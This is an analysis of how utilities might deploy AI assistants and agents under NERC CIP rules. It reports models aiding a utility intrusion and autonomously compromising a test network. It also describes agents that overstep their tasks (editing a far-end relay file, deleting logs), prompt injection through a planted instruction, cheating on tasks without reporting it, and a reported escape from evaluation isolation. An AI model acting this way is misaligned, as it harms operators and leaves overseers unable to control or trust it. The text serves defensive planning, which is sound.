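Attackers look for paths too, and AI has made that quicker. *AI in the Breach*, from the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack on the water and drainage utility that serves metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos examined more than 350 files that Gambit Security had recovered from a campaign against Mexican government bodies. In January 2026, an unknown intruder got into the utility's office network with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The intruder had not previously aimed to attack OT and showed no real knowledge of it. While surveying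 the office network, Claude identified a server that links business systems to the industrial side and rated it a valuable target. The attempt to get in through that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control system.

The server's login kept the intruder out, which gives some support to isolation. There was no air gap, however, because office machines could reach the login page. Some utilities have also been protected because most criminals would not recognize an industrial gateway, but in Monterrey the model supplied that knowledge within hours.

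Dragos concludes that the AI brought no new ability to attack industrial equipment but left defenders less time between a break-in to the office network and an attempted attack on the plant. It recommends both strong network perimeters and monitoring inside control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the case supports the advice, and CIP-015 is based on similar reasoning.

### Closed paths stay closed

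Closed paths into a network can reopen when a contractor leaves a modem plugged in, or when someone relaxes a firewall rule for a test and forgets to restore it. CIP-010 therefore requires a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months. That interval is easier to justify if finding a way through a well-built network takes rare skill and a long time.

A test published in December 2026 makes this much harder to believe. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that AISI staff built without deliberately adding a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's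 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A security firm helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network owned by a fictional commercial research company, so despite its name it has nothing to do with power plants. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team watched the network or responded, and that the network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.

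Even with those limits, the result is a reason to doubt expert reviews that conclude no path exists. The setup mistake is another, because specialists built this network for a security test and still left an unplanned opening. The result is not evidence against a true air gap, because the models started inside the network and never had to reach a disconnected machine.

Defenders can use the same ability. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. A utility could run such a model against a copy of its network after every significant change, without waiting for the next assessment.

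### Why an assistant is hard to isolate

The first difficulty is that most developers of the strongest models sell access over the internet and don't provide copies. Google is among the exceptions, having offered versions of Gemini for hardware on a customer's premises. Otherwise, a utility that wants everything on-site will use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The penalty for doing so has been shrinking, at least by one measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by closed ones. Cyber tasks are also only a rough guide to grid work.

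A lag of a few months hardly matters for finding a page in a procedure, but it could matter for diagnosing a new kind of disturbance. Hardware may be a bigger limit, because the largest open models need expensive servers and a model that fits on a laptop is far weaker. Both of the open models AISI named come from Chinese companies, and some utilities will rule them out on principle.

The second difficulty is that an isolated assistant lacks live data. It can't summarize alarms it doesn't receive or draft a sound switching order without knowing which breakers are open. If it works from yesterday's export, it may also write a switching sequence that is logical but out of date because the grid has changed since then.

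The third difficulty is that people can carry information across the perimeter themselves. Suppose an operator in the middle of a disturbance describes the problem to a chatbot on an office computer, reads the reply and types the suggested steps into the EMS. The model has influenced the switching, and the operator has sent details of the grid outside the building, even though no data crossed the perimeter over a network. Similarly, an engineer might ask a hosted assistant for a script that converts relay settings, then carry it into the substation on a USB drive. CIP-010 requires precautions against malicious code on such drives, but a malware scan won't catch an unintentional error in the script.

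Banning chatbots from the control room won't stop engineers from using them in the office. Providing an approved assistant on-site would help more, because staff would have less reason to use another one. Utilities should also test model-written code as they would test code from an outside supplier. Neither step does much to control advice that an operator reads and remembers.

### Three arrangements compared

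A utility that wants an assistant for operations has three main ways to connect it.

| | On-site model | Data pushed out one way | Hosted model with a return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Mostly open-weight, limited by local hardware | Any | Any |
| Data | Live, and the model can request more | A live copy of whatever the utility chose to export | Live, and the model can request more if the utility allows it |
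| How answers reach the operator | On the control-room screens | On a separate screen outside the control network | On the control-room screens |
| Could it operate equipment? | Yes, if it has the tools | Only through a person | Yes, if it has the tools |
| Main security cost | Complex new software inside the border | Grid data sits with another company | The same, plus a path into the control network from outside |
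| If the internet link fails | Keeps working | Stops | Stops |

Running the model on-site keeps the data on the utility's premises, and existing rules can cover this setup. The server gets the same rating as the systems around it, with all the duties that rating carries, and the utility needs staff who can maintain it. EPRI's aLLarMa can run on-site.

Sending data out through a diode gives access to the best models and leaves no network route back in, but it makes the assistant clumsy to use. The assistant can't look up a measurement that nobody exported, and a person has to carry its answer back. That person may mistype a breaker number or, under pressure, copy a bad suggestion without checking it.

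A return path makes the assistant easier to use but removes most of the protection. Anyone who takes over the provider's systems, or the utility's account with the provider, gains a route toward the control network. The service may also be down when operators need it most, since a storm that damages power lines can damage communications too.

For live operations, the on-site model is the best of the three, even if it is some months behind. One-way export suits monitoring and after-the-fact analysis. A hosted model with a return path is reasonable for work such as next-day outage review, provided the path ends in a business system, not the control network.

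The US Department of Energy gives similarly cautious advice in its voluntary Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile, published on December 1, 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the department's 244-page document does not assume that cloud services suit every OT use, and its evaluation step ends in a formal decision on whether to proceed. It also lists the controls that the cloud provider is responsible for, and a utility could use that list when negotiating a contract. It refers readers to their compliance authority for regulatory questions and mentions the CIP standards only once in its main text.

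### Why the CIP standards fit cloud hosting badly

The wording of the CIP standards is compatible with both Kroposki's view that they rule out cloud services and the PNNL speaker's view that they don't. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, no CIP requirement specifically forbids a utility to put medium- or high-impact systems in the cloud, but in practice utilities can't do it. A tool outside the 15-minute definition, however, can run in the cloud today, subject to the rules on information.

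The obstacle for the higher-rated systems is producing the evidence an auditor expects: a list of devices and proof that each one sits inside a perimeter, receives security patches and is kept in a room with controlled entry. A cloud provider may move a customer's software among thousands of machines during the day and is unlikely to produce such records for every machine. Folkerth gives the example of "serverless" services, which run a customer's code without giving the customer a particular machine to manage.

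Folkerth adds that perimeter rules don't carry over well to the cloud either, because there "identity is the new perimeter". Zero trust follows this idea by checking who or what is making each request, even if the request comes from inside the network. It suits an assistant better than a perimeter does, because it can limit which records the assistant reads as well as which machines it contacts. Zero trust is harder to apply in a substation, where old controllers often can't check identity.

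Keeping everything on-site also has security drawbacks. Folkerth reports that on-premises tools for detecting attacks on individual computers are becoming less capable and more expensive than their cloud versions. LLM products could easily follow the same pattern, with on-site editions that arrive late and lack features.

### Order No. 919 and the CIP-100 drafts

In March 2026, FERC's Order No. 919 approved the virtualization standards, including CIP-005-8, which covers the perimeter. The package changes the perimeter wording to allow other security models, most obviously zero trust, but doesn't require anyone to switch. FERC notes that the perimeter-based design "continues to be a valid network security model".

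A utility that adopts the new standards can therefore run an on-site model on virtual machines under rules written for virtualization. The order does not cover cloud-hosted models. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment, asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly, but FERC ruled the request outside the scope of the proceeding.

NERC is handling cloud services in a separate project. Its drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit them into the existing standards, with one new standard, CIP-016, to cover what didn't fit. Folkerth recalls that this required too many changes and a "huge" CIP-016. The team then switched to a parallel set of standards, the CIP-100 series, with numbers that mirror the existing ones. A utility could keep following the existing standards for systems with no cloud component, but would have to use the new series for systems with one. It could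 also choose the new series for all its systems.

The drafts set objectives and let the utility decide how to meet them, which it describes in a system security plan. HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* explains that the plan would also record how the utility and its cloud provider divide responsibility. The new terms include "Cyber Security Zones" and "conduits". In industrial security, a zone is usually a group of systems with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between zones.

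A hosted model that helps operate the grid could comply with such rules, though it can hardly comply with the current ones. But the plan would be limited by what the utility knows about its provider. An assistant's vendor may rent its model from a second company, which runs it in the data centers of a third. In comments on an earlier white paper, companies largely supported the parallel approach but worried about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely, and some wanted field trials before final approval. An LLM product would make a good trial case because it would show early whether a utility can get the facts it needs from such a chain of suppliers.

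No part of the series is in force. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), NERC posted drafts of CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113 for informal comment from July 8 to August 21, 2026, with formal ballots expected later that year. The team had aimed to start voting in September, but Alrich reports that it now concedes voting won't start until early 2027, and perhaps later. He blames the cloud problem almost entirely on outdated definitions.

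### Grid information in a hosted model

Even if an assistant can't affect the grid within 15 minutes, the utility has to control who sees the information staff send it. BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) is information that someone could use to gain access to a BES Cyber System or threaten its security. NERC's definition excludes single facts that pose no threat alone, such as a device name, but includes network diagrams and collections of addresses. An assistant can turn harmless facts into BCSI by gathering them. For example, a searchable index of five years of alarms and outage notes may reveal how a whole substation is wired, even if each alarm message names only one relay.

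Mejia's *Grid Transformation* explains that two requirements apply to BCSI that Texas utilities keep in the cloud. CIP-011 requires a utility to identify its BCSI and protect its confidentiality. CIP-004 requires it to authorize each person's access, review that access regularly and remove it promptly when someone leaves. Slides by the regional regulator Texas RE (2026) show that the current versions base protection on the access a utility has given people, wherever the data is stored, rather than on designated storage locations as the old versions did.

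This has made it practical to use BCSI in the cloud since January 1, 2024, but Energy Central reported in mid-2025 that very few utilities had done so. Auditors may now pay more attention to BCSI. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* notes that NERC has moved it under the security heading of its 2027 monitoring priorities.

Encryption solves most of the problem of storing files with an outside provider, because the utility keeps the keys and the provider's staff can't read the data. A hosted LLM, however, has to work on readable text, so the utility needs to know whether the provider keeps that text, which employees could look at it, and whether it is used to train later models. Some processors can shield data from the provider's staff while the model is using it, but the utility then needs proof that its provider has turned this protection on.

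The rules also cover access by people, but they set no terms for an agent that searches the whole index for an employee cleared to see only part of it.

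## Identity and access rights for AI agents

The CIP standards protect control systems partly by vetting the people who log in to them. An AI agent can use the same logins, but it can't undergo a criminal background check, and it has no last day of employment to prompt the removal of its access. It can also take hundreds of steps after a single login, most of which nobody chose in advance.

### What CIP-004 requires for each person

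NERC's *CIP-004-8*, which FERC approved in March 2026, applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that staff can reach from outside. Its purpose is to reduce the risk from "individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems". The table lists its main requirements alongside what a utility could do for an agent.

| When | Duty for a person | Applied to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Confirm the person's identity | Possible if the agent has its own keys |
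| Before access | Check seven years of criminal records | No direct counterpart |
| Before access, then at least every 15 months | Train the person in nine subjects, from access controls to recovery plans | The utility can write rules into the agent's instructions, but the model may not follow them |
| Before access | Authorize access on the basis of need | Possible, and the need can be as narrow as one task |
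| Every calendar quarter | Verify that everyone with active access has an authorization record | Possible with a register of agents |
| At least every 15 months | Verify that each account's privileges are correct and necessary | Possible, but the agent's tools may have changed several times since the last review |
| Within 24 hours of a termination | Remove remote access and unescorted physical access | Possible in seconds, once someone decides to retire the agent |
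| By the end of the next day, once the utility decides a transferred employee no longer needs access | Revoke that access | The same |

The utility must repeat the background check every seven years, and contractors' staff need one too. In defined emergencies it may let people in without the check or the training.

CIP-004-8 does not forbid utilities from giving an AI agent a login, and it sets no conditions for doing so. The standard's 15-month review covers all user accounts, which would include an agent's. But its example of good evidence shows that privileges suit the work of the "people assigned to each account", and an agent's account may have nobody assigned to it. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Alrich opposes rewriting CIP-004 to treat agents as vetted people.

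### Interactive Remote Access

NERC uses the term Interactive Remote Access for a session that a person starts from outside a utility's perimeters to reach a protected network. The definition now in force describes it as "User-initiated access by a person employing a remote access client" and excludes "system-to-system process communications". That exclusion would cover a server that collects a substation's measurements every few seconds.

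NERC's *CIP-005-8* sets three main controls on remote sessions. A person may enter only through an Intermediate System, a server between the outside network and the protected one that admits only authorized users. The utility must encrypt the connection as far as that server. The person must also log in there with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a token. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025) lists the same controls for the version now in force.

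System-to-system traffic needs none of the three. The firewall rules still apply, and the utility must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's connection.

The revised definition, which becomes mandatory in 2028, adds sessions that reach older equipment through a converter. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022) gives the example of a user who connects remotely to the serial port of a substation relay. The definition also adds the interfaces through which administrators manage shared hardware. But it still requires the session to be "by a person" and still excludes system-to-system communication.

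NERC explains that the wording matches the control because a batch process can't read a code from a token and type it in. The drafting team gave that reason in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. An agent that can operate a desktop and read its user's messages can often enter such a code. CIP-005-8 also accepts digital certificates as proof, and software can hold those without help. Passing a two-factor login therefore no longer shows that the user is a person.

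### Why an agent fits neither category

When an engineer logs in through the Intermediate System and then lets an agent take over her session, the session is Interactive Remote Access and all three controls apply. The token proves that she was present at login, but not that she chose the actions taken afterward.

Suppose a user types a request and leaves, and the agent opens its own connection an hour later. A utility could argue that a person initiated the access, since the user asked for the work. It could also argue that this was system-to-system communication, since one program connected to another. If an alarm starts the agent and no person is involved, the wording favors system-to-system communication, and the agent needs neither the Intermediate System nor the second authentication factor that would be required if a person had initiated the access.

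The exclusion makes sense for conventional software, which repeats the same exchange and whose behavior the utility can describe beforehand. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just read. In that respect it is more like a human user, though it can work much faster and no one has vetted it.

ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities, explains in *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019) that it can't determine what software started a session and can see only the communication protocol. Its auditors therefore check whether the firewall permits any protocol capable of interactive use from somewhere other than an Intermediate System. They would treat an agent that uses remote desktop software like a person, but an agent that sends requests to a database interface could pass as ordinary machine traffic, even if it can do more damage. A utility can avoid this problem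 by sending every connection in which a model chooses the commands through an Intermediate System.

Agents on servers inside the perimeter are still not covered, because both versions of the definition exclude sessions that begin there. NERC gives the example of a control center operator working with field devices. That operator has passed a background check and sits in a guarded room, but an agent inside the perimeter would get the same exemption without any vetting.

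### Tool, service account or separate identity

A transmission line usually has a protective relay at each end, in two different substations. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to rename the relay settings files for one substation consistently and archive duplicates. The agent notices that the trip setting in one file differs from the setting in its counterpart at the far end of the line. It assumes the difference is a mistake and edits the far-end file, which it wasn't asked to touch. It can do this because it is using the engineer's access rights, which cover both substations. The difference was deliberate, and a technician later loads the altered file into the relay.

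The utility could have treated the agent as the engineer's tool, run it under a service account (a login that belongs to a program), or given it its own identity.

| | Engineer's tool | Service account | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights available to the agent | All of the engineer's | Usually whatever any of its users might need | Those the utility granted for the task |
| Log entry | The engineer changed the file | The service account changed the file | A named agent changed the file, at this engineer's request |
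| Missing from the log | That software chose the change | Who asked for the work | Why the model made the change |
| Who answers within the utility | The engineer | The account's owner, if it has one | The engineer for the request, the agent's owner for its rights |

NERC holds the utility responsible in all three cases, because the standards bind companies, not their employees or software.

Treating the agent as a tool is simple. A vetted person remains responsible and has a reason to check the work, and CIP-004 needs no changes. Engineers already answer for the scripts they run, but they can read a script first, and it will normally do the same thing each time. The engineer could not have read the agent's steps in advance, and she can't show from the log that the change wasn't hers. If the relay later trips a healthy line, the investigators may conclude that she made a typing error, send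 her for retraining and leave the agent running.

A service account at least separates the software's actions from people's, and the utility could restrict it to the settings files. If ten engineers use the same agent, however, the file server's log won't show which of them made a request, so someone has to match the log against the agent's own records. Several people may also know the account's password. CIP-004-8 requires the utility to change a shared password within 30 days after someone who knows it leaves, but only for high-impact systems and the systems that control access to them.

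In its May 2026 guide, ASD's ACSC recommends that developers give each agent a separate identity, building it as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. The guide also recommends that the operator keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent not on it, and regularly compare the register with the agents running. Credentials should expire when the job is complete.

Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, would have protected the settings file. If the agent had been able to write only to one substation's folder, its attempt to change the far-end file would have failed, and the engineer would have seen from the refusal that something was wrong. A separate identity with write access to both substations' folders would have improved the log entry but not prevented the change. Renaming files doesn't require permission to edit their contents, so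 the utility could also give the agent a renaming tool and no editing tool.

Giving each AI agent its own identity takes more work than letting it use an engineer's login. Someone has to own each agent and define its tasks, and old relays can't check certificates, so a server in front of them has to do it. The extra work is worthwhile for any agent that can write to operational files or systems. Using the engineer's login is easier to defend when the agent can only read, or when the engineer sees each change before the software saves it.

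### Confused deputies, stale permissions and sub-agents

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to do something for a user who lacks those rights. The agent in the relay example did more than the engineer asked but stayed within her authority. If the agent ran under a broad service account, however, a contractor who may only read settings could ask it to change one, and the file server would accept the change. ASD's ACSC describes a similar case in which a user without administrator rights asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

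The remedy is to check each action against the rights of both the agent and the requester, and to permit only what both may do. The same check would stop an agent from searching a whole index of grid information for an employee cleared to see only part of it. The check is less useful against prompt injection. If an engineer asks an agent to read a relay manual that contains a hidden instruction, the resulting action carries her authority and may pass the check. Narrow task permissions limit the damage.

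Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. Some agent software checks its rights only at startup, and ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision. CIP-004's deadlines add to the problem because they suit the pace of human work. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make more than 17,000 in the 24 hours that a utility has to remove a dismissed employee's remote access. The guide recommends rechecking identity and authorization at every request through a central service. If that service fails during a storm, the agent should stop, so staff need another way to do any urgent work they have given it.

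Sub-agents make permissions harder to trace. The agent tidying the settings files might start one sub-agent to compare them and another to rename them. If both use the parent's credentials, the sub-agent comparing files can also change them, though it only needs to read them, and the log shows a single identity for all three agents. ASD's ACSC recommends separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. It also recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and blocking any unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. With such a record, an investigator could trace a changed file back to the engineer's request. CIP-004's quarterly check would be little help, because a sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes.

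Bad behavior can spread between agents too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents working alone rarely cheated, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. These were not grid tasks, but the results weaken the guide's recommendation to have several agents approve moderate-risk actions, because agents that read the same shared record are not independent reviewers.

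### What could replace a background check

A criminal record check is useful because past conduct is some guide to future conduct, and because a person with a clean record has something to lose. An agent can't fear prosecution, and the closest thing it has to a record is how its model behaved in tests.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a case much like the relay example, in which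 an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The differences are large enough to matter when a utility chooses a model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This makes the choice harder for utilities that want an on-site model, which will usually be open-weight.

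Even so, a low average rate is weak evidence about how an agent will behave at one plant, because it can hide a problem with one kind of task. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8%. If the plant's work resembled that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means a utility can't check how closely the items match its own work.

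The rate also depends on how people set up the agent. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with differently worded instructions. The strictest wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but stricter instructions made four of the models cheat more. A plant's own prompts, tools and documents could shift the rate in either direction. According to ASD's ACSC, agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated.

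Cheating by AI agents is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or another model's judgment, and that both can be unreliable. Asking the agent is also unreliable. When AISI questioned models that had tried to cheat, the models did not always admit it, and they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. A utility therefore needs logs that the agent can't edit, rather than relying on the agent's account of its work.

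Overeagerness may be a bigger risk than cheating. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43.4%, and best describes what happened to the settings file. Unauthorized access makes up 6.6% and reward hacking 6.0%. The user reports are unverified, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of all the work agents do, so they don't show how often an agent oversteps.

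A high cheating rate on tests is a good reason to reject a model, but a low rate is not a reason to trust one, since a model that rarely cheats may still be incompetent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse behavior.

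A utility would learn more by testing the whole agent on a copy of its own files. Efroni plants opportunities to cheat that software can detect automatically, and a utility could do something similar. It could leave the far-end settings files open to editing, ask the agent to tidy up one substation's files, and then compare the files before and after. The test would need many runs. If 300 runs produce no unwanted change, the true rate of unwanted changes is probably below about 1%. That estimate applies only to similar tasks and to the same model, instructions and tools.

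CIP-004 could require the ordinary background check for everyone who can change an agent's instructions, tools or permissions, since those people can affect the control system without logging in to it.

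## Vendor access and model updates

Many of the people who can change an agent's model, instructions or tools work for its vendor, not the utility. The CIP standards have rules for vendors' remote connections (CIP-005 and CIP-003), purchasing (CIP-013) and software changes (CIP-010). A hosted model is hard to fit under any of these rules, because it needs a permanent connection and the vendor can change its behavior without changing any machine the utility owns.

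### Detecting and cutting off vendor sessions

Few utilities can maintain everything they own, so they let vendors connect to their systems. A turbine maker may watch a generator's vibration readings from its own monitoring center and log in to adjust a controller. An EMS vendor may log in at night to find out why state estimation keeps failing. Anyone who steals a vendor's credentials gets the same access, possibly at dozens of utilities.

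FERC raised this problem in 2016, when it ordered the first supply chain standard. Alrich (2016) quotes FERC's aim that utilities should be able to "rapidly disable remote access sessions in the event of a system breach". CIP-005 now requires utilities to have methods for identifying and disabling active vendor sessions. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirements in Depth Part 2* (2019), the rule covers every network perimeter that contains a high-impact system, as well as medium-impact systems that vendors can reach from outside. It applies to machines as well as people. Ferris's diagram for Texas RE labels the outside party "Vendor Remote User or System".

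A similar rule covers the firewalls, login servers and door-access systems that protect the control system, and it also requires that the utility be able to stop the vendor from reconnecting. NERC's *CIP-005-7 Implementation Guidance* (2020) gives the example of a vendor who must pass a login screen and a second authentication step on an Intermediate System. The utility can block the vendor's next attempt by disabling the vendor's account.

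### Low-impact sites

Low-impact sites had no such duty until CIP-003-9 took effect on April 1, 2026. An owner that allows vendors remote access must now have methods for determining when they are connected, disabling their access and detecting malicious traffic over those connections. The rule would apply to a maintenance contractor's AI agent that can log in to 40 solar plants. Each owner must be able to shut the agent out, but nobody has to be able to stop it at all 40 plants at once.

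CIP-003-9 doesn't define "vendor". In *CIP low impact from the ground up*, Folkerth advises utilities to prepare for auditors who read the word broadly. He recommends treating any non-employee with remote access as a vendor, unless they have had the same screening and training as an employee and use equipment that the utility issues and manages. His advice is about contract staff, but an outside company's AI agent would fail to meet at least the screening condition, so it would count as a vendor too.

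The approved successor, CIP-003-11, adds requirements to authenticate remote users and protect their credentials in transit. It also requires companies to detect malicious communications in all traffic entering or leaving a low-impact system, not only those on vendors' connections. FERC (2026) estimates that 1,673 companies will each spend about $15,000 on paperwork over three years, and that small ones will each spend about $19,000 more to implement the standard. Two members of the public objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but not to respond to them. FERC declined to add a response requirement, citing the incident response plans that low-impact sites must have. Wider detection is of little use against an AI agent's mistakes, because a wrong setting sent by a vendor's agent isn't malicious traffic.

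### Which company is the vendor

Suppose a relay manufacturer sells a utility an alarm assistant. The software runs in the control center but sends each question to a model made by an AI company, which rents servers from a cloud provider. The utility has a contract only with the manufacturer, but an engineer at the AI company could change the assistant's answers, and an intruder at the cloud provider might be able to read the utility's questions.

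For remote sessions, a broad reading of "vendor" makes more sense than one that covers only the manufacturer, because the utility needs to be able to cut off anyone who can influence the control room, whether or not they have a contract with the utility. In purchasing, the utility has leverage only over the manufacturer, so the contract has to make the manufacturer obtain matching commitments from the other two companies and warn the utility before it switches to another company's model.

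NERC's *Supply Chain Procurement Language* (2025), a non-binding guideline, mentions AI only briefly but recommends a shared responsibility matrix, a table of who is responsible for what. Filling one in for the alarm assistant would probably show that nobody had agreed to tell the utility when the model changes.

### Cutting off a model the product depends on

It is unclear whether the assistant's link to its model counts as a vendor session. The product opens the connection from inside the control center, and nobody at the AI company logs in. But the CIP-005 rule covers system-to-system access and doesn't specify which side must start it, though the rule for firewalls and login servers covers only "vendor-initiated" connections.

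It is better to judge the link by what the replies can do. If the product turns them into tool calls, a computer at the vendor's end is choosing commands that run inside the control center, and the utility should treat the link as a vendor session. If the replies only appear as text on a screen, the narrower reading is defensible, though the utility should still be able to cut the link.

Staff can easily cut the link by removing a firewall permission or revoking the key with which the product identifies itself. But cutting off the model stops the assistant, whereas a turbine keeps running when the utility cuts off its maker's technician. If the AI company announces a break-in during an ice storm, while operators are relying on the alarm summaries, the shift supervisor may well decide to leave the link up until the storm has passed, in which case the ability to disable it quickly is of very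 little use.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual work. For alarm summaries, that means keeping the raw alarm list on screen and having enough staff to read it. A weaker on-site model could still do some of the summarizing. The utility should also find out what else uses the link to the vendor. If license checks, security patches and model calls all go to the same address, the utility can't stop the model calls without stopping the rest.

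### A patch and a model update under CIP-010

NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, requires a baseline configuration for high- and medium-impact systems and for the devices that protect them or share their network. The baseline records five things:

- the operating system and its version, or the firmware if there is no operating system
- commercial and open-source software that someone intentionally installed, with versions
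- custom software
- the network ports through which other machines can reach the device
- the security patches applied

In this example, the alarm assistant's local software runs on a server that belongs to a high-impact system. The table shows how the process applies to an operating-system patch for that server and to a new version of the hosted model.

| Step in CIP-010-4 | Operating-system patch | New version of the hosted model |
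|---|---|---|
| Verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way | Staff check the publisher's digital signature | No file arrives, so there is nothing to check |
| Authorize and document the change | A manager approves a change ticket | Nobody opens a ticket, because no baseline item changes |
| Work out which security controls the change could affect | The patch might open a port or stop the antivirus software | Not triggered |
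| Test before installation (high-impact systems only) | Staff try the patch on a test server | Not triggered |
| Verify afterward that the security controls still work | Staff check the ports and the antivirus software, and record the results | Not triggered |
| Update the baseline within 30 days | Staff add the patch to the list | The baseline is still accurate |
| Check for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days (high-impact systems and devices on their network) | A scan matches the new baseline | A scan matches the old baseline |

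The assistant's behavior may have changed a good deal in the meantime, even though the utility has complied with CIP-010 throughout. For example, the old version might have put a transformer's temperature alarm at the top of its summary, while the new one might group it with routine equipment notices.

Even if a model update did trigger the process, the required tests check that security controls such as firewalls and antivirus software still work, not whether the summaries have become worse. Utilities usually test a new EMS release thoroughly anyway, because a bad one would disrupt their work, but they can do so only if they know about it.

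Network monitoring under CIP-015 can't be relied on to detect a model update. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains that the baseline for this monitoring is how a network normally behaves, rather than how its devices are configured. That behavior can look the same after a model update, because the same server exchanges the same kind of encrypted traffic with the same address.

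An on-site model is easier to control because it changes only when someone replaces the file that contains it. It is debatable whether that file counts as "software", since the program that runs the model may keep its old version number, but a utility should record the file anyway and check where it came from. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cyber evaluation and ran code on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company whose site distributes many open-weight models. A utility that downloads a model from any such site should check the file against a signature or checksum that it gets separately from the model's developer.

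### Changed instructions, tools and documents

Besides the model, vendors can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question. Suppose operators complain that the alarm summaries are too long, and the vendor adds an instruction to keep them under 100 words. Nobody notices a difference in a quiet week, but in a storm with 400 alarms the assistant has to leave out far more than before. No baseline item changes if the prompt is stored on the vendor's servers. The same is probably true if it is in a settings file on the utility's own server, because the baseline records software versions and not settings.

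If a new tool requires someone to install a connector, the baseline's software list changes and the process starts. If the tool is already in the product and an administrator only switches it on, the list stays the same, even though the assistant may have gone from drafting switching orders to submitting them. Ampyx Cyber describes a vendor turning on a new feature in a product that a utility had approved two years earlier.

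Documents are the hardest to track because they change so often. A utility might issue a revised switching procedure and leave the old one in the folder that the assistant searches. The assistant may then find the old version for some questions and the new one for others, depending on how each question is worded. The baseline doesn't list documents, and the employee who uploads the revised procedure has no reason to think of the upload as a change to a control-room system.

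### What the approved successor covers

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which becomes mandatory in 2028, no longer requires a baseline. A utility must instead authorize changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" that it uses to comply with CIP-005 or CIP-007. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that a list of installed software loses its value when management software can start an application on whichever server is free. The drafting team also concluded that updating a document within 30 days of a change is not a security objective.

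"Behavior" here refers to how security controls such as firewall rules, login methods and antivirus software behave. A model update could lead an assistant to recommend a different breaker without changing any of those controls. CIP-010-5 does give software updates as an example of a relevant change, but a hosted model isn't installed on the utility's systems. Switching on a new tool would need authorization if it required a new firewall permission, but probably not if it used an existing connection.

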